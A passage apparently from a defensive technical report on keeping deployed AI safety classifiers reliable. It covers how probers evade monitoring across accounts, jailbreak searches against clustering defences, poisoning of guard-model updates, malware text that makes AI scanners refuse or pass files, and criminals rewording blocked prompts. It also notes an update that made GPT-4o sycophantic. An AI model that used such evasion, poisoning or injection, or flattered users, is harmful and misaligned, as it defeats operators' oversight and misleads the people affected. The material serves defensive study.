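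Spreading the queries over many accounts defeats the alarm. If 100 accounts that otherwise behave normally each send two of the probing queries, each account gets only about 0.6 extra flags. Adding up the flags for the whole service does not help either, because the daily total is around 200,000 and varies by about 450 by chance, while the prober adds only 60. The operator has to work out which queries belong together, and the content of the queries may be more useful for this than the flags.

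Liu and colleagues tested a detection method that uses only the content of queries. It converts queries into embeddings and measures how far the distribution of a new batch differs from that of past harmless traffic. The alarm threshold comes from comparing harmless batches with one another, so the operator needs no examples of attacks. The attackers in the experiment were copying a model's abilities, not probing a security filter. In the tests of batch size, where 5% of the queries came from the attacker, the method detected 1.2% of such batches when they contained 100 queries and 74.4% when they contained 1,500, with false alarms on no more than 1.2% of harmless batches. Chance variation matters less in a larger batch, but waiting for more queries delays the alarm.

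Those tests covered five of the 14 combinations of attack and normal traffic. Across all 14, the method caught 59.0% of the large batches with 5% attack queries and 93.7% of those with 10%. An older detector, PRADA, did not transfer from images to text. In its original form it did no better than chance, raising alarms for 51.6% of harmless users and 49.0% of attackers.

The method fails if attackers are already present while the operator collects the reference traffic. When 5% of the reference queries came from attackers, the alarm went off for 62.7% of harmless batches, but for only 0.3% of batches in which 5% of the queries were attacks. This happened because the batches with attacks resembled the reference traffic more closely than the harmless batches did. Anomaly detectors that keep updating their baseline for normal traffic have a similar weakness.

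### Comparing each query with earlier ones

A defender can also compare each new query with earlier ones, because an attacker searching for a pattern usually sends many near-copies. Researchers first developed such defences for image classifiers. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes methods that look for similar queries or for accounts with many queries near the decision boundary. It also notes that harmless series, such as stills from a security camera, can look suspicious.

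To detect probing in text, the defender has to compare the meanings of queries, and many harmless users ask similar questions. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, tested a defence that groups queries from all accounts by their embeddings. Once a group contains five queries, a second language model reads a sample and judges whether the group is harmful. If it is judged harmful, the system blocks every later query that falls into that group.

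The researchers tested this defence with two automated searches, one of them the Institute's, on 35 harmful requests. The Institute's search succeeded for 77% of the requests against a filter that judged each query alone, and the other search succeeded for 80%. With the groups, the rates fell to 0% and 9%. The defence works because the attacker soon receives only blocks, which give no hint about what to try next.

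But it also blocked 3.5% of harmless queries, compared with 0.35% for the filter alone. In the earlier example, with 9,900 harmless items a day, it would block about 347 of them instead of 35. The main attack runs contained no harmless traffic, which may have made the groups easier to judge than they would be in a real service. Attackers who adapted their searches to the defence succeeded for up to 100% of the requests. An attacker can also cause the defence to block more harmless queries. With 250 queries, 0.1% of all traffic, the researchers raised the share it blocked by about five percentage points.

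Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built the design to catch cyberattacks that an attacker splits into innocent-looking tasks for many accounts (*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, 2026). With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, their monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks and wrongly refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. A monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 55% at the same false positive rate. In a stream of 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, a 1.47% rate means interrupting about 400 harmless conversations, which is more than the number of harmful ones. The advantage of grouping conversations shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew.

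Six testers with full access to Brown's monitor then attacked it for two months. They tended to reuse variants of the same jailbreak in several sessions, even after changing accounts, and the monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated. This is direct evidence that human probing, like automated probing, leaves a pattern across sessions that a filter judging one conversation at a time would miss.

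### Accounts that nobody can link

Operators can often link accounts through payment details or network addresses. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tested what can be detected from the queries alone when these links fail. Khilar took real chatbot traffic from WildChat and inserted 50 accounts that were working together to copy a model's abilities. Three detectors looked for groups of accounts whose topics were unusual in the same way, compared with groups in earlier weeks. On 17 weeks of traffic not used to design them, the detectors caught simple campaigns 86% to 100% of the time, with false alarms in about 2% of cases. Detectors that examined each account separately had caught almost none in tests on earlier weeks.

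Attackers made up 14% to 50% of the monitored accounts in this test, an unusually large share. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught them and kept false alarms low. Fifty attacking accounts on a service with 100,000 would make up 0.05%. A campaign that started slowly, while the detectors were still learning what was normal, cut one detection rate from 98% to 32% and another from 89% to zero.

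Harmless groups limit how many attackers any such detector can catch, because students with the same homework or a company testing a model can also send similar queries from several accounts. Suppose a harmless group that behaves exactly like the attackers appears in 5% of weeks. A detector that catches the attackers with probability p will also flag that group with probability p, so it raises false alarms in at least 5% × p of weeks. If the operator accepts false alarms in only 1% of weeks, the detector can catch the attackers at most 20% of the time. In Khilar's test, harmless groups that ran a public set of maths questions through three or ten accounts set off the detectors between 34% and 100% of the time.

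Someone probing a security filter may be easier to spot than someone copying a chatbot's skill at mathematics, because many of the probing queries have to be harmful or nearly so, and the filter will flag some of them. None of these experiments tested whether this makes it easier to detect someone building a surrogate of a filter.

Probing is hard to notice when every query is acceptable by itself. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who split 91 harmful tasks into requests that ordinary users also make, and sent them from accounts the service could not link. They allowed a defence to block at most 1% of harmless requests for the same things and 0.5% of unrelated harmless requests. All ten defences they tested either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded those limits. In one comparison, attackers with a fixed plan succeeded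 47.2% of the time, while those who learned from which requests were allowed or blocked succeeded 99.4% of the time. They conclude that a defence needs something beyond the queries, such as reliable links between accounts or a cost for opening new ones.

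## Tests of drift alarms, second classifiers and retraining

An operator who cannot tell which accounts belong together can still monitor the classifier's scores, because this requires no labels. A drift alarm compares recent scores with older ones and alerts the operator when they differ too much.

### An alarm on scores

A common measure of the difference is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For every possible score, the software works out what share of the reference scores lies at or below it, then does the same for the recent scores. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. Suppose a guard model gives scores from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe):

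| Score | Reference scores at or below it | Recent scores at or below it | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 80% | 62% | 18 points |
| 0.3 | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| 0.5 | 95% | 84% | 11 points |
| 0.9 | 99% | 95% | 4 points |

If no other score has a larger gap, the statistic is 0.20. Two windows of ordinary traffic also differ a little by chance, so the operator needs a threshold. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, ran streams of harmless prompts through the monitor, noted the largest gap in each, and chose a threshold that about 3% of those gaps exceeded. For one guard, the threshold was 0.292 with a reference of 100 scores and 0.187 with a reference of 500, so a gap of 0.20 would set off only the second alarm. When 30% of the items were of a new kind, the monitor detected the change in 4 of 10 streams with the smaller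 reference and in all 10 with the larger one.

The statistic is insensitive to small campaigns. Let F be the share of old items at or below some score, G the same share for a new kind of item, and q the new kind's share of recent traffic. If nothing else changes, the gap at that score is

(1 − q)F + qG − F = q(G − F)

The absolute value of G − F is at most 1, so the gap is at most q, apart from chance variation. A campaign that makes up 1% of traffic moves the statistic by at most 0.01, far below either threshold.

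Other alarms, such as CUSUM, add up small deviations over a long period. In a simulation by Leong, CUSUM caught 80% of changes when the new items made up 4% of traffic, after about 930 items. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov alarm did not reach that detection rate until the new items made up 20%. When Leong tried CUSUM on more varied harmless traffic, one run raised false alarms in nearly every stream, while the results of another run of the same experiment barely changed. Leong did not reconcile the two runs, so it is unclear whether CUSUM would work in practice.

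### What the alarm detected

The four guards in the main experiment were Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and two much smaller models based on Microsoft's DeBERTa. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind, nearly all from harmful sources. The five new kinds included paraphrases, public jailbreaks and prompts with a suffix from GCG, one of the automatic attack programs described earlier.

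The alarm went off in all 800 runs, and Leong counted 86.8% of them as valid detections. In the rest, it went off before the new prompts arrived or also went off on a paired stream with no change. With windows of 100 scores, the average delay was 39.7 items. This is about what the formula predicts, because every item after the change was new and the window needed some 20 to 30 of them before the gap could pass a threshold between 0.2 and 0.3.

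These are easy conditions, because traffic turned from harmless to almost entirely harmful all at once. The experiment also measured changes in scores, not loss of accuracy. One of the five kinds consisted of long prompts with a harmful passage inside harmless text. The software cut every prompt to its first 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in 200 of the 300. The alarm still went off, after an average of 25 to 47 items depending on the guard.

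False alarms occurred in 2% to 9.5% of harmless streams of 500 items. A service with 10,000 items a day would get roughly one false alarm every two or three days with the best guard and two a day with the worst. The true rates may be higher, because Leong set the thresholds partly on the prompts used to test them. When Leong tested one guard on a mixture of general chat, code, creative writing and longer conversations, its false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Leong had removed every prompt the guard scored above 0.5, so the alarms came from items that the guard passed. Setting a new threshold on the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. An operator can also set the threshold on real traffic, as long as it is free of attacks.

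The alarm did worst on attacks that successfully evaded the guard. Leong collected 22 prompts that GCG had altered until the DeBERTa guard scored them as safe, and streamed them to that guard in 40 runs. The guard's alarm missed them in 38 runs. A successful evasion gets a score typical of harmless text, so the alarm has little change to detect. The same prompts raised the scores of Llama Guard, which GCG had not targeted, and set off its alarm in 14 of 40 runs.

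### A second classifier

Leong then used this difference by comparing two guards' scores on each item. Of 100 prompts attacked with GCG, 49 scored below the DeBERTa guard's threshold of 0.5. For 37 of those 49 (75.5%), Llama Guard's score differed enough to flag the prompt. When Leong replaced the attack's suffixes with random ones of the same length, the comparison flagged only 6 of 49, so Llama Guard was not just reacting to gibberish.

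The second model could have the same design as the first. The other DeBERTa guard flagged 46 of the 49, and adding Llama Guard raised that to 48. But Leong set each pair's threshold so that about 5% of clean inputs would exceed it. If the models disagree as often on ordinary traffic, 10,000 items a day would produce about 500 flags.

OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, a general-purpose model that newer ones have since overtaken, did better on false alarms. It scored 41 of the 49 as unsafe and wrongly flagged 7 of 1,000 harmless prompts. At that rate, the 9,900 harmless items in the earlier example would cause about 69 false alarms a day, and the calls would cost about 33 cents. The system then flags whatever either model flags, so it is in effect a larger classifier with the false positives of both. When Leong translated the prompts into Spanish, gpt-4o-mini caught only 31.

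These results cover only one kind of attack, by someone who ignores the second model. Leong also tested an attacker with full access to both models who tried to lower both scores at once. Both scores ended below 0.5 on 11 of 20 prompts, though some had started there. Among the 13 prompts that both models had first scored as unsafe, the attacker succeeded on 6 (46%), and with so few prompts the true rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 71%. The two models were successive training stages of one network, which probably made the attack easier than it would be against two unrelated guards. But Leong's search used an imperfect method for the second model, so a better attacker might succeed more often.

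Another simulated attacker tried to fool the first model while keeping the two scores close together. It often got stuck because, if the second model's score stays near 1, lowering the first score widens the gap between them. At the setting Leong used, the two aims balance when the scores are 0.25 apart, and 9 of the 14 blocked attempts stopped with the first score near 0.75. The protection was unreliable, since it blocked 14 of 20 attempts on one pair of models but only 3 of 10 on another, and an attacker can choose different aims.

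### Judges that returned no score

Leong found a much simpler failure in reasoning models, which write out hidden working before they answer. Providers let customers cap the tokens in a reply, and the hidden working counts towards the cap. With a cap of 16 tokens, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no valid score for any of 100 prompts, because they used all 16 tokens before writing an answer. With a cap of 500, they returned scores for 99 or 100 of the prompts and separated harmful from harmless ones perfectly.

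The effect of an empty reply depends on how the surrounding software treats it. Leong's program recorded it as 1, the most unsafe score, so 12 of 31 models in an early screen appeared to flag everything. Leong first attributed this to the models' training. A program that recorded an empty reply as "safe" would have passed every harmful prompt.

A less extreme cap could be harder to notice. With o3, half of the simple harmless prompts received a score at a cap of 46 tokens, but half of the harmful prompts with GCG suffixes did so only at 117. At 80 tokens, Leong's fitted curve gives a valid score for more than 99% of the harmless prompts, while only 13% of the attacked ones received one. An operator who chose the cap by trying ordinary prompts would not notice the problem. The harmful prompts were also longer and stranger, so the experiment does not show which property used up the tokens.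 Whatever the cause, an easy remedy is to count an empty reply as an error and send the item to another model or a person.

### Repair after an alarm

An alarm alerts the operator to a change but doesn't show how to respond. Leong tested a guard that returns a set of possible labels, designed to contain the right one 90% of the time, and refers an item to a person when the set contains both labels or neither. After the switch to paraphrased prompts, the sets contained the right label only 18% to 40% of the time. Leong then tested a repair that needs no new labels. It gives more weight to old labelled items that resemble the new traffic and recalculates the sets.

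For one DeBERTa guard, this raised the figure from about 40% to 79%. For the other three guards, it recovered at most ten percentage points on any kind of change. Their embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, enough for a simple classifier to separate old items from new ones perfectly. No old item counted as similar to the new traffic, so all of them received the same minimum weight and the weighting had no effect. Compressing the embeddings to 32 coordinates helped two guards on public jailbreaks, raising Llama Guard's figure from 56% to 89%. However, a set that contains both labels always includes the correct one, and Leong did not measure how many items the repaired system would refer to people.

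Sandoval and Topcu attach two small linear probes to a guard's internal activations, one for items the guard calls safe and one for items it calls unsafe. Each probe estimates the chance that the verdict is wrong, and the system reverses verdicts that are probably wrong. An alarm, which needs no labels, goes off when these estimates get worse over many items. The operator then labels 300 new items, refits the probes and tests them on another 300. The guard itself stays the same.

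To test the alarm, Sandoval and Topcu gradually added items from a category of harm absent from the probes' training data, until it made up 30% of traffic. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, when the new category had reached a median of 11.5% of traffic and about 420 of its items would have arrived. A plain Kolmogorov–Smirnov alarm on the guard's scores also went off in all 100 runs, slightly later, at 13.4%. The score alarm raised no false alarms in 90 clean streams, while the probes raised 14. As alarms, the probes were hardly better than the scores, so their main advantage is that an operator can repair them with little effort.

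The repair met its standard in 79 of 100 episodes, using a median of 600 labels and at most 1,500. The standard allowed the share of harmful items caught and the share of harmless items blocked to each be up to five points worse than before the drift. The accepted update caught more harmful items than the old probes in only 44 of the 79 episodes. The other 35 apparently passed because the system was still within tolerance or because the test was imprecise, with a standard error of three to seven points. With a standard error of five points, an update that caught a share of harmful items ten points lower than before the drift would still pass the test for harmful items about one time in six.

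In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) retrain the classifier itself, a small language model that moderates online comments. They track seven signals, any of which can trigger an update. They trained the model on older comments from news sites and tested it on comments from 2017. Four of the signals need no human judgement: change in the text, the model's uncertainty, its average score and the share of comments it flagged. None of these four went off. The other three did, but two are based on human ratings of attacks on identity groups and the third is a count of missed toxic comments, so an operator without labels would not have started the update.

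In a second test, they moved a model from one dataset to DynaHate, whose writers had set out to fool classifiers. This time three of the label-free signals also raised alarms. But such a sudden switch is a much larger shift than most services would face from month to month.

| | Sandoval and Topcu | Xin and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Estimated errors, without labels | Any of seven signals; on dated comments, only those that needed labels or ratings |
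| What changes | Small probes beside the guard | The classifier and its threshold |
| Labels | Median 600, at most 1,500 | 800 for training, chosen from a larger labelled pool |
| Source of labels | Another language model | Human annotators |
| Result | 79 of 100 episodes back within tolerance; more harm caught in 44 | False negative rate 15.5% to 12.2% on dated comments, 28.9% to 14.8% on DynaHate |

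Sandoval and Topcu's labels came from GPT-5-Nano, which disagreed with human annotators on about 7% of items in the dataset used for repairs. Human labels would cost more. Xin and colleagues needed more than 800 labels, because they picked the 800 examples partly by looking for toxic comments that the model had scored as harmless, which requires labels for the whole pool. The DynaHate pool contained 3,000 comments, half of them reserved for setting the threshold.

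The improvement on DynaHate is also less impressive than it looks. The published accuracy and miss counts imply that the false positive rate rose from about 63% to 71%. The updated model was right about 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for a model that called every comment toxic. Xin and colleagues chose each threshold to catch 85% of toxic comments where possible, using old data for the old model and new data for the updated one. The updated model caught 85.2%, so a new threshold alone might have achieved much of the gain. The false positive rate on the dated comments stayed near 21%, so the smaller improvement there is more convincing.

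They also report that choosing difficult examples worked better than choosing examples at random. That comparison is doubtful because the three methods do not appear to have used the same test set, as they were supposed to. On the dated comments, the figures for random updating imply that a third of the test comments were toxic, while the figures for the other two methods imply half.

In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) compared malware classifiers that they never retrained, retrained at regular intervals or retrained only when an alarm detected drift. Across 400 experiments, retraining after alarms gave nearly the same accuracy as regular retraining in fewer rounds. The alarms did not need labelled files, but retraining did.

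### What it costs to measure misses

To measure a false negative rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, an operator needs about

n = (1.96 / m)² × p(1 − p)

harmful items. For a rate of 5% and a margin of two percentage points, this gives 98 × 98 × 0.0475, or about 456. If 1% of traffic is harmful, a random sample has to contain some 45,600 items to include that many. At a minute each, labelling them would take 760 hours, or 19 working weeks for one analyst. If one item in 1,000 is harmful, the number of items rises to about 456,000.

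Labelling every flagged item and a sample of the passed ones hardly reduces the work, because at a 5% false negative rate only about one passed item in 2,000 is a miss. Reading the highest-scoring passed items would take less work if most misses were near the threshold, but prompts successfully altered by GCG scored about 0.01, and Sandoval and Topcu also note that missed harmful items tend to come with confident "safe" verdicts.

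Detecting a large increase in a classifier's false negative rate takes far fewer labels than measuring the rate precisely. Suppose an operator labels random traffic until it has found 50 harmful items, and investigates if the classifier missed six or more of them. This rule would trigger an investigation about 4% of the time if the false negative rate were 5%, and 95% of the time if it were 20%. If 1% of traffic is harmful, the check takes about 5,000 labels, or 83 hours at one minute per label. A stored collection of harmful items would avoid most of that work for the kinds of attack it contains.

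When harmful items are rare, it is also hard to test a repair before approving it. Sandoval and Topcu's 300 test items included many harmful ones because their dataset did. In traffic with 1% harmful items, a random sample of 300 would contain about three, too few for a useful estimate of the false negative rate.

### How repair gives attackers a way in

A system that learns from recent traffic also learns from whatever attackers put there. Sandoval and Topcu tested this, without an attacker in mind, by running several campaigns in a row. After each repair, they added the latest category of harm to the traffic that the alarm treated as normal. Two of their five sequences ended with a campaign that raised no alarm. In the longest sequence, more than half of the "normal" traffic had become attack material. Planted points shift a detector's moving mean in a similar way, but here the operator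 had correctly labelled items at every repair.

Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, attacked a malware classifier together with its drift detector. Each month the detector picks the 500 files that least resemble the training data, and an analyst examines them and blocks any malware. Those 500 made up 8% of the month's files in one dataset and 12% in the other. Malware gets through only if the classifier labels it harmless and the detector leaves it out of the 500.

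The simulated attacker knew a tenth of the training data and could not change labels. It planted correctly labelled harmless files that contained a trigger, and later added the same trigger to malware. Yang and colleagues assumed the worst case, in which every file added during retraining came from the attacker. The attack was very effective against the classifier alone. On one dataset, with 100 planted files, the classifier classified between 87% and 100% of malware with the trigger as harmless, and 1,000 files worked at least as well.

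Planting more files sometimes made the attack less successful against the classifier and the detector together. One of the detectors, CADE, uses a neural network to compress each file into a short list of numbers, as few as eight, and measures how far the file lies from the centre of the harmless class. The network is trained to place files of the same class close together while keeping enough detail in the list to reconstruct the original file. A few planted files fit near the centre, but hundreds of different ones don't, because the network has to keep them distinguishable. It therefore moves files with the trigger outwards, including malware, which the detector becomes more likely to send to the analyst.

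The measured distances partly support this explanation. In one set-up, the average distance of triggered malware from the harmless centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of planted files rose from 100 to 1,000. The distance hardly changed when the attacker designed the trigger with a different kind of model. On the second dataset, a network with 128 numbers showed a larger relative increase than one with eight, even though it had more room. Crowding may therefore not be the whole cause.

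This helps an operator little, since the attacker can plant fewer files. But a test with a large amount of poison can make a system look safer than it is. The type of detector also matters. When Yang and colleagues altered malware without poisoning any data, large changes fooled the classifier, but CADE flagged the altered files as unusual. Large changes often made Transcendent easier to fool, because it treats files far from the classifier's boundary as typical, and these changes moved the malware far onto the harmless side.

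Guard models built on language models are also vulnerable through their updates. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that poisoning about 1% of a guard model's update data caused false negative rates of up to 96%.

### Fast updates and checked updates

Fast updates shorten the time during which a new attack works, but they leave less time to find planted examples. In the earlier example, the rise in the false negative rate from 5% to 20% lets through 15 more harmful items a day, so delaying a repair for three days of checks lets through 45 more. Suppose a poisoned update would let an attacker send ten harmful items a day past the guard for 60 days before anyone noticed, a total of 600. The checks would then prevent more misses than they cause, on average, if they had more than a 7.5% chance of stopping such an update. A worse new attack, or a backdoor that the operator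 would discover within a week, would favour the fast update. Operators have to guess the most important number in this calculation, because nobody has measured how often real updates contain poison.

The checks must also suit the threat. Three days of accuracy tests may not reveal a backdoor. Provenance checks and limits on each sender's contribution address poisoning more directly. The classifier's own labels are the fastest to get, but they kept the jailbreak detector accurate only when attacks changed slowly and the detector was accurate to begin with.

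A temporary rule that only adds flags cannot create a new miss, so an operator can deploy it within hours, while the retrained model is still being checked. Such rules need an expiry date and a limit on how much traffic they may block, because an attacker could use them to get harmless items blocked.

The operator can also run the old model beside the new one for a while and examine items that the old model flags and the new one passes. If these make up 1% of 10,000 daily items, reviewers must label 100 items a day. Some will be false alarms that the update has fixed. But if the new model has a backdoor and the old one does not, harmful items with the trigger will be among them, provided the old model recognises the underlying attack. The comparison can't expose attacks that the old model never recognised, and those attacks may be the reason for the update.

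## What deployed systems have recorded

Researchers arranged the failures in nearly all the studies described so far, whereas operators' reports and incident databases record failures that happened in deployed systems. ATLAS, run by the US non-profit MITRE, is the largest public collection of attacks on AI systems. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), ATLAS grades a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident.

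These grades don't indicate how often a technique worked, or how anyone knows what caused a failure. For security judgements, grading the evidence for the cause is more useful. A cause is observed if somebody found it in the affected system, inferred if it only fits the symptoms, and possible if researchers have produced the failure in a test. Many reports describe attempts, so it also matters whether a deployed classifier returned a wrong verdict.

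### Faulty versions that reached users

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025, although nobody had retrained the models. On 5 August, the company's software began sending 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

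Two more faults began in late August. The second fault was a wrong setting that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the answer, such as Thai characters in English text. The third was in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. In December 2024, Anthropic had found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token and added a workaround. In August 2025, it corrected what it took to be the cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding the compiler fault. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next.

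| Fault | Began | First fix | Days | Evidence for the cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | 4 September | 30 | Observed |
| Tokens that did not belong | 25 August | 2 September | 8 | Observed |
| Compiler error, Haiku 3.5 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September | 9 or 10 | Observed |
| Compiler error, Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August | 12 September | 17 or 18 | Inferred from users' reports |
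| Compiler error, Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August | Date not given | – | Suspected, but Anthropic could not reproduce it |

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not tell these complaints from the usual ones and opened an investigation only late that month. It marked the incident as resolved in its public log, *Model output quality* (2025), on 17 September, 43 days after the first fault began.

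Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, checks some answers by hand and releases changes to a small group first. These checks missed the three faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations, and the faults produced a confusing mix of complaints.

The postmortem does not report whether any security verdict changed. Later sentences in a chatbot's long answer can make up for one odd word, but a classifier's output leaves less room for correction. If a guard model answers with a single word and the software drops "unsafe", the answer may well become "safe".

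The first fault would have been hard to find with an ordinary accuracy test. Misrouted requests made up 0.8% of traffic, so if half of them had received a wrong verdict, a test of 1,000 items would have shown four extra errors. If the normal error rate were 5%, chance alone would typically move the count by about seven. A snapshot test on a correctly configured server would have missed the fault. But some customers would have been affected far more than average, because the software tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same wrong server.

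OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a fault that was discovered much faster. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

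OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and so had a trial of the new version with a small number of users. Some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in the trial liked it. None of its required pre-release tests measured sycophancy.

The update clearly caused the behaviour, but OpenAI only inferred which part of it was responsible. Its early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. One was a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

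ChatGPT's users see its answers, so a change of tone was noticeable within days. If a guard model became too lenient, its errors would be much more likely to go unnoticed.

### False reports and planted memories

Attackers can also submit false user feedback. Gmail users can report a message as "not spam", and Google uses these reports to train its spam filter. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview by a Google researcher, says that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly marked huge numbers of their own emails as not spam. Google saw at least four large attempts of this kind between late November 2017 and early 2018.

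Google directly observed these attempts to poison the training of a deployed security classifier. But Bursztein does not report whether the filter let through more spam afterwards. The filter was also an older design that combined a linear classifier, a neural network, a reputation system and other components.

Bursztein recommends releasing a new classifier only if it correctly judges a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages. This is in addition to the limit on each user's training examples and the trial run beside the old classifier, both described earlier. He warns that attackers also use false reports to make a system penalise legitimate content.

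The security company Kaspersky writes on its research site, Securelist, that poisoning is far more dangerous to its anti-spam model than deceptive emails are, because outsiders cannot interact with the model directly. Its example is Gmail, however, so it adds a second company's opinion without documenting another case.

A more recent report concerns the memories of AI assistants, which store facts and instructions for later conversations. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts from 31 companies in links in email traffic. Many of the links were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Besides requesting a summary, the prompts contained an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Such an instruction arrives by prompt injection, but once the assistant has stored it, it works like a planted document and can influence later answers.

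Microsoft observed the links but does not report how many assistants stored the instructions or how many answers changed as a result. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. It also calls the practice a growing trend, but a count from one 60-day period cannot show growth.

All the prompts came from real businesses promoting themselves. None of the published examples resembles the false write-ups that misled agents in the *Poisoned Playbooks* experiments. The closest example came from a security vendor that wanted assistants to treat it as an authority on security. If an assistant with that memory also triaged alerts, it might give too much weight to the vendor's claims, but Microsoft did not observe this.

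### Malware with messages for AI scanners

Some attackers put text for an AI scanner into the malicious file itself. This is prompt injection, not poisoning.

The npm package eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2 imitates a popular programming tool. Koi Security, whose AI system looks for attempts to manipulate scanners, found a line in version 1.2.1 assuring the reader that the code was legitimate. The package had been on npm since February 2024. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it was still available in December 2025 and that users had downloaded it 18,988 times.

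The package stayed available for nearly two years, but that is not evidence that the text deceived scanners. OSV's *MAL-2024-1019* (2024), an entry in a public database, has listed the package as malicious since 20 February 2024. The listing may have begun with an earlier version that lacked the text, but the package still remained available long after it had been identified as malware. Koi's own system flagged the file because of the text.

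Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a sample called Skynet, which an anonymous user uploaded to VirusTotal in June 2025. It contained an instruction to report that the file was free of malware. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 ignored the instruction when the researchers tested them. The program looked unfinished, and the researchers could only guess why its author had included the instruction.

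The attempts in 2026 were more capable. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, examined a sample of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through software packages. Its text did not claim that the file was safe. Instead, it imitated forbidden material so that a language model would refuse to continue. Cohen's employer, the security company JFrog, gave the same file to several models:

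| Model | How JFrog used it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | Chatbot, programming interface and coding agent | Refused every time |
| Gemini | Programming interface | Refused |
| Gemini | Chatbot | Identified the malware |
| ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local Qwen model | Not specified for each model | Identified the malware and the planted text |

In the cases that ended in a refusal, the model had often started describing the suspicious code before a separate safety filter replaced its answer. A refusal, like the empty replies in Leong's experiments, becomes a missed detection only if the surrounding software counts "no answer" as "nothing found". Cohen recommends treating text meant to manipulate an analyser as a sign of malice in itself.

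These tests show that a missed detection is possible, but Cohen does not report that any customer's scanner passed the file. He also does not say how many times JFrog repeated each test, and he expects the results to change as providers adjust their filters. Other features of the package, such as code that ran automatically at installation, exposed it without the use of a language model.

An analysis quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* similarly concludes that text in a related sample could derail simple systems that give the start of a file to a language model, but that conventional detection rules still work. SC Media reports that the wider campaign affected 473 package artifacts. That figure measures how far the malware spread, not how many scanners it evaded.

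### Attackers who test against a classifier

Criminals have probed malware detectors for years. Saul and colleagues cite a finding that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public scanners such as VirusTotal, read the results and revise the code until no scanner detects it. Bursztein describes underground services that check files against antivirus products, and others that disguise files and guarantee they will go undetected.

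These practices are well documented, but the targets were conventional antivirus products. They also show a limit of batch monitoring. If an attacker tests files on a public scanner or a private copy of a product, the company that later receives the malware never sees the test queries, which only the scanning service could notice.

CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) describes how researchers at Skylight Cyber probed a commercial neural network that detected malware and worked out which properties influenced it. They could then alter about 85% of the malicious files they tested so that Cylance's product classified them as safe. Cylance measured a 50% success rate in its own tests.

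Cylance learned of the flaw on 18 July, released a patch three days later and said it had fully fixed the problem. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published attack, but thought the properties the classifier still used would almost certainly allow other attacks. Its note does not mention criminals using the flaw.

The other case involved Proofpoint's email filter. According to PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS records, researchers built a surrogate of the filter and used it to find words that raised or lowered an email's score. They then wrote malicious emails that the real filter scored favourably. The case includes every step of an attack through a surrogate, but researchers carried it out, and the filter predates today's language-model judges.

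MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) includes a newer case involving real criminals. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 used the exposed credentials of Microsoft customers to enter the Azure OpenAI Service and sold access to others. Citing Microsoft, MITRE reports that the group reworded blocked prompts to get past the filters, and that people who bought access generated non-consensual sexual images of celebrities.

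This is the best-documented case of probing against the safeguards of a generative AI service. Microsoft observed the repeated attempts, and the images show that the filters allowed requests they should have blocked. But MITRE does not specify whether those filters were language models, how many attempts the group needed, or whether it found a pattern that worked reliably. The stolen credentials also made bans less effective, since each ban would block a legitimate customer while the group switched to another account.

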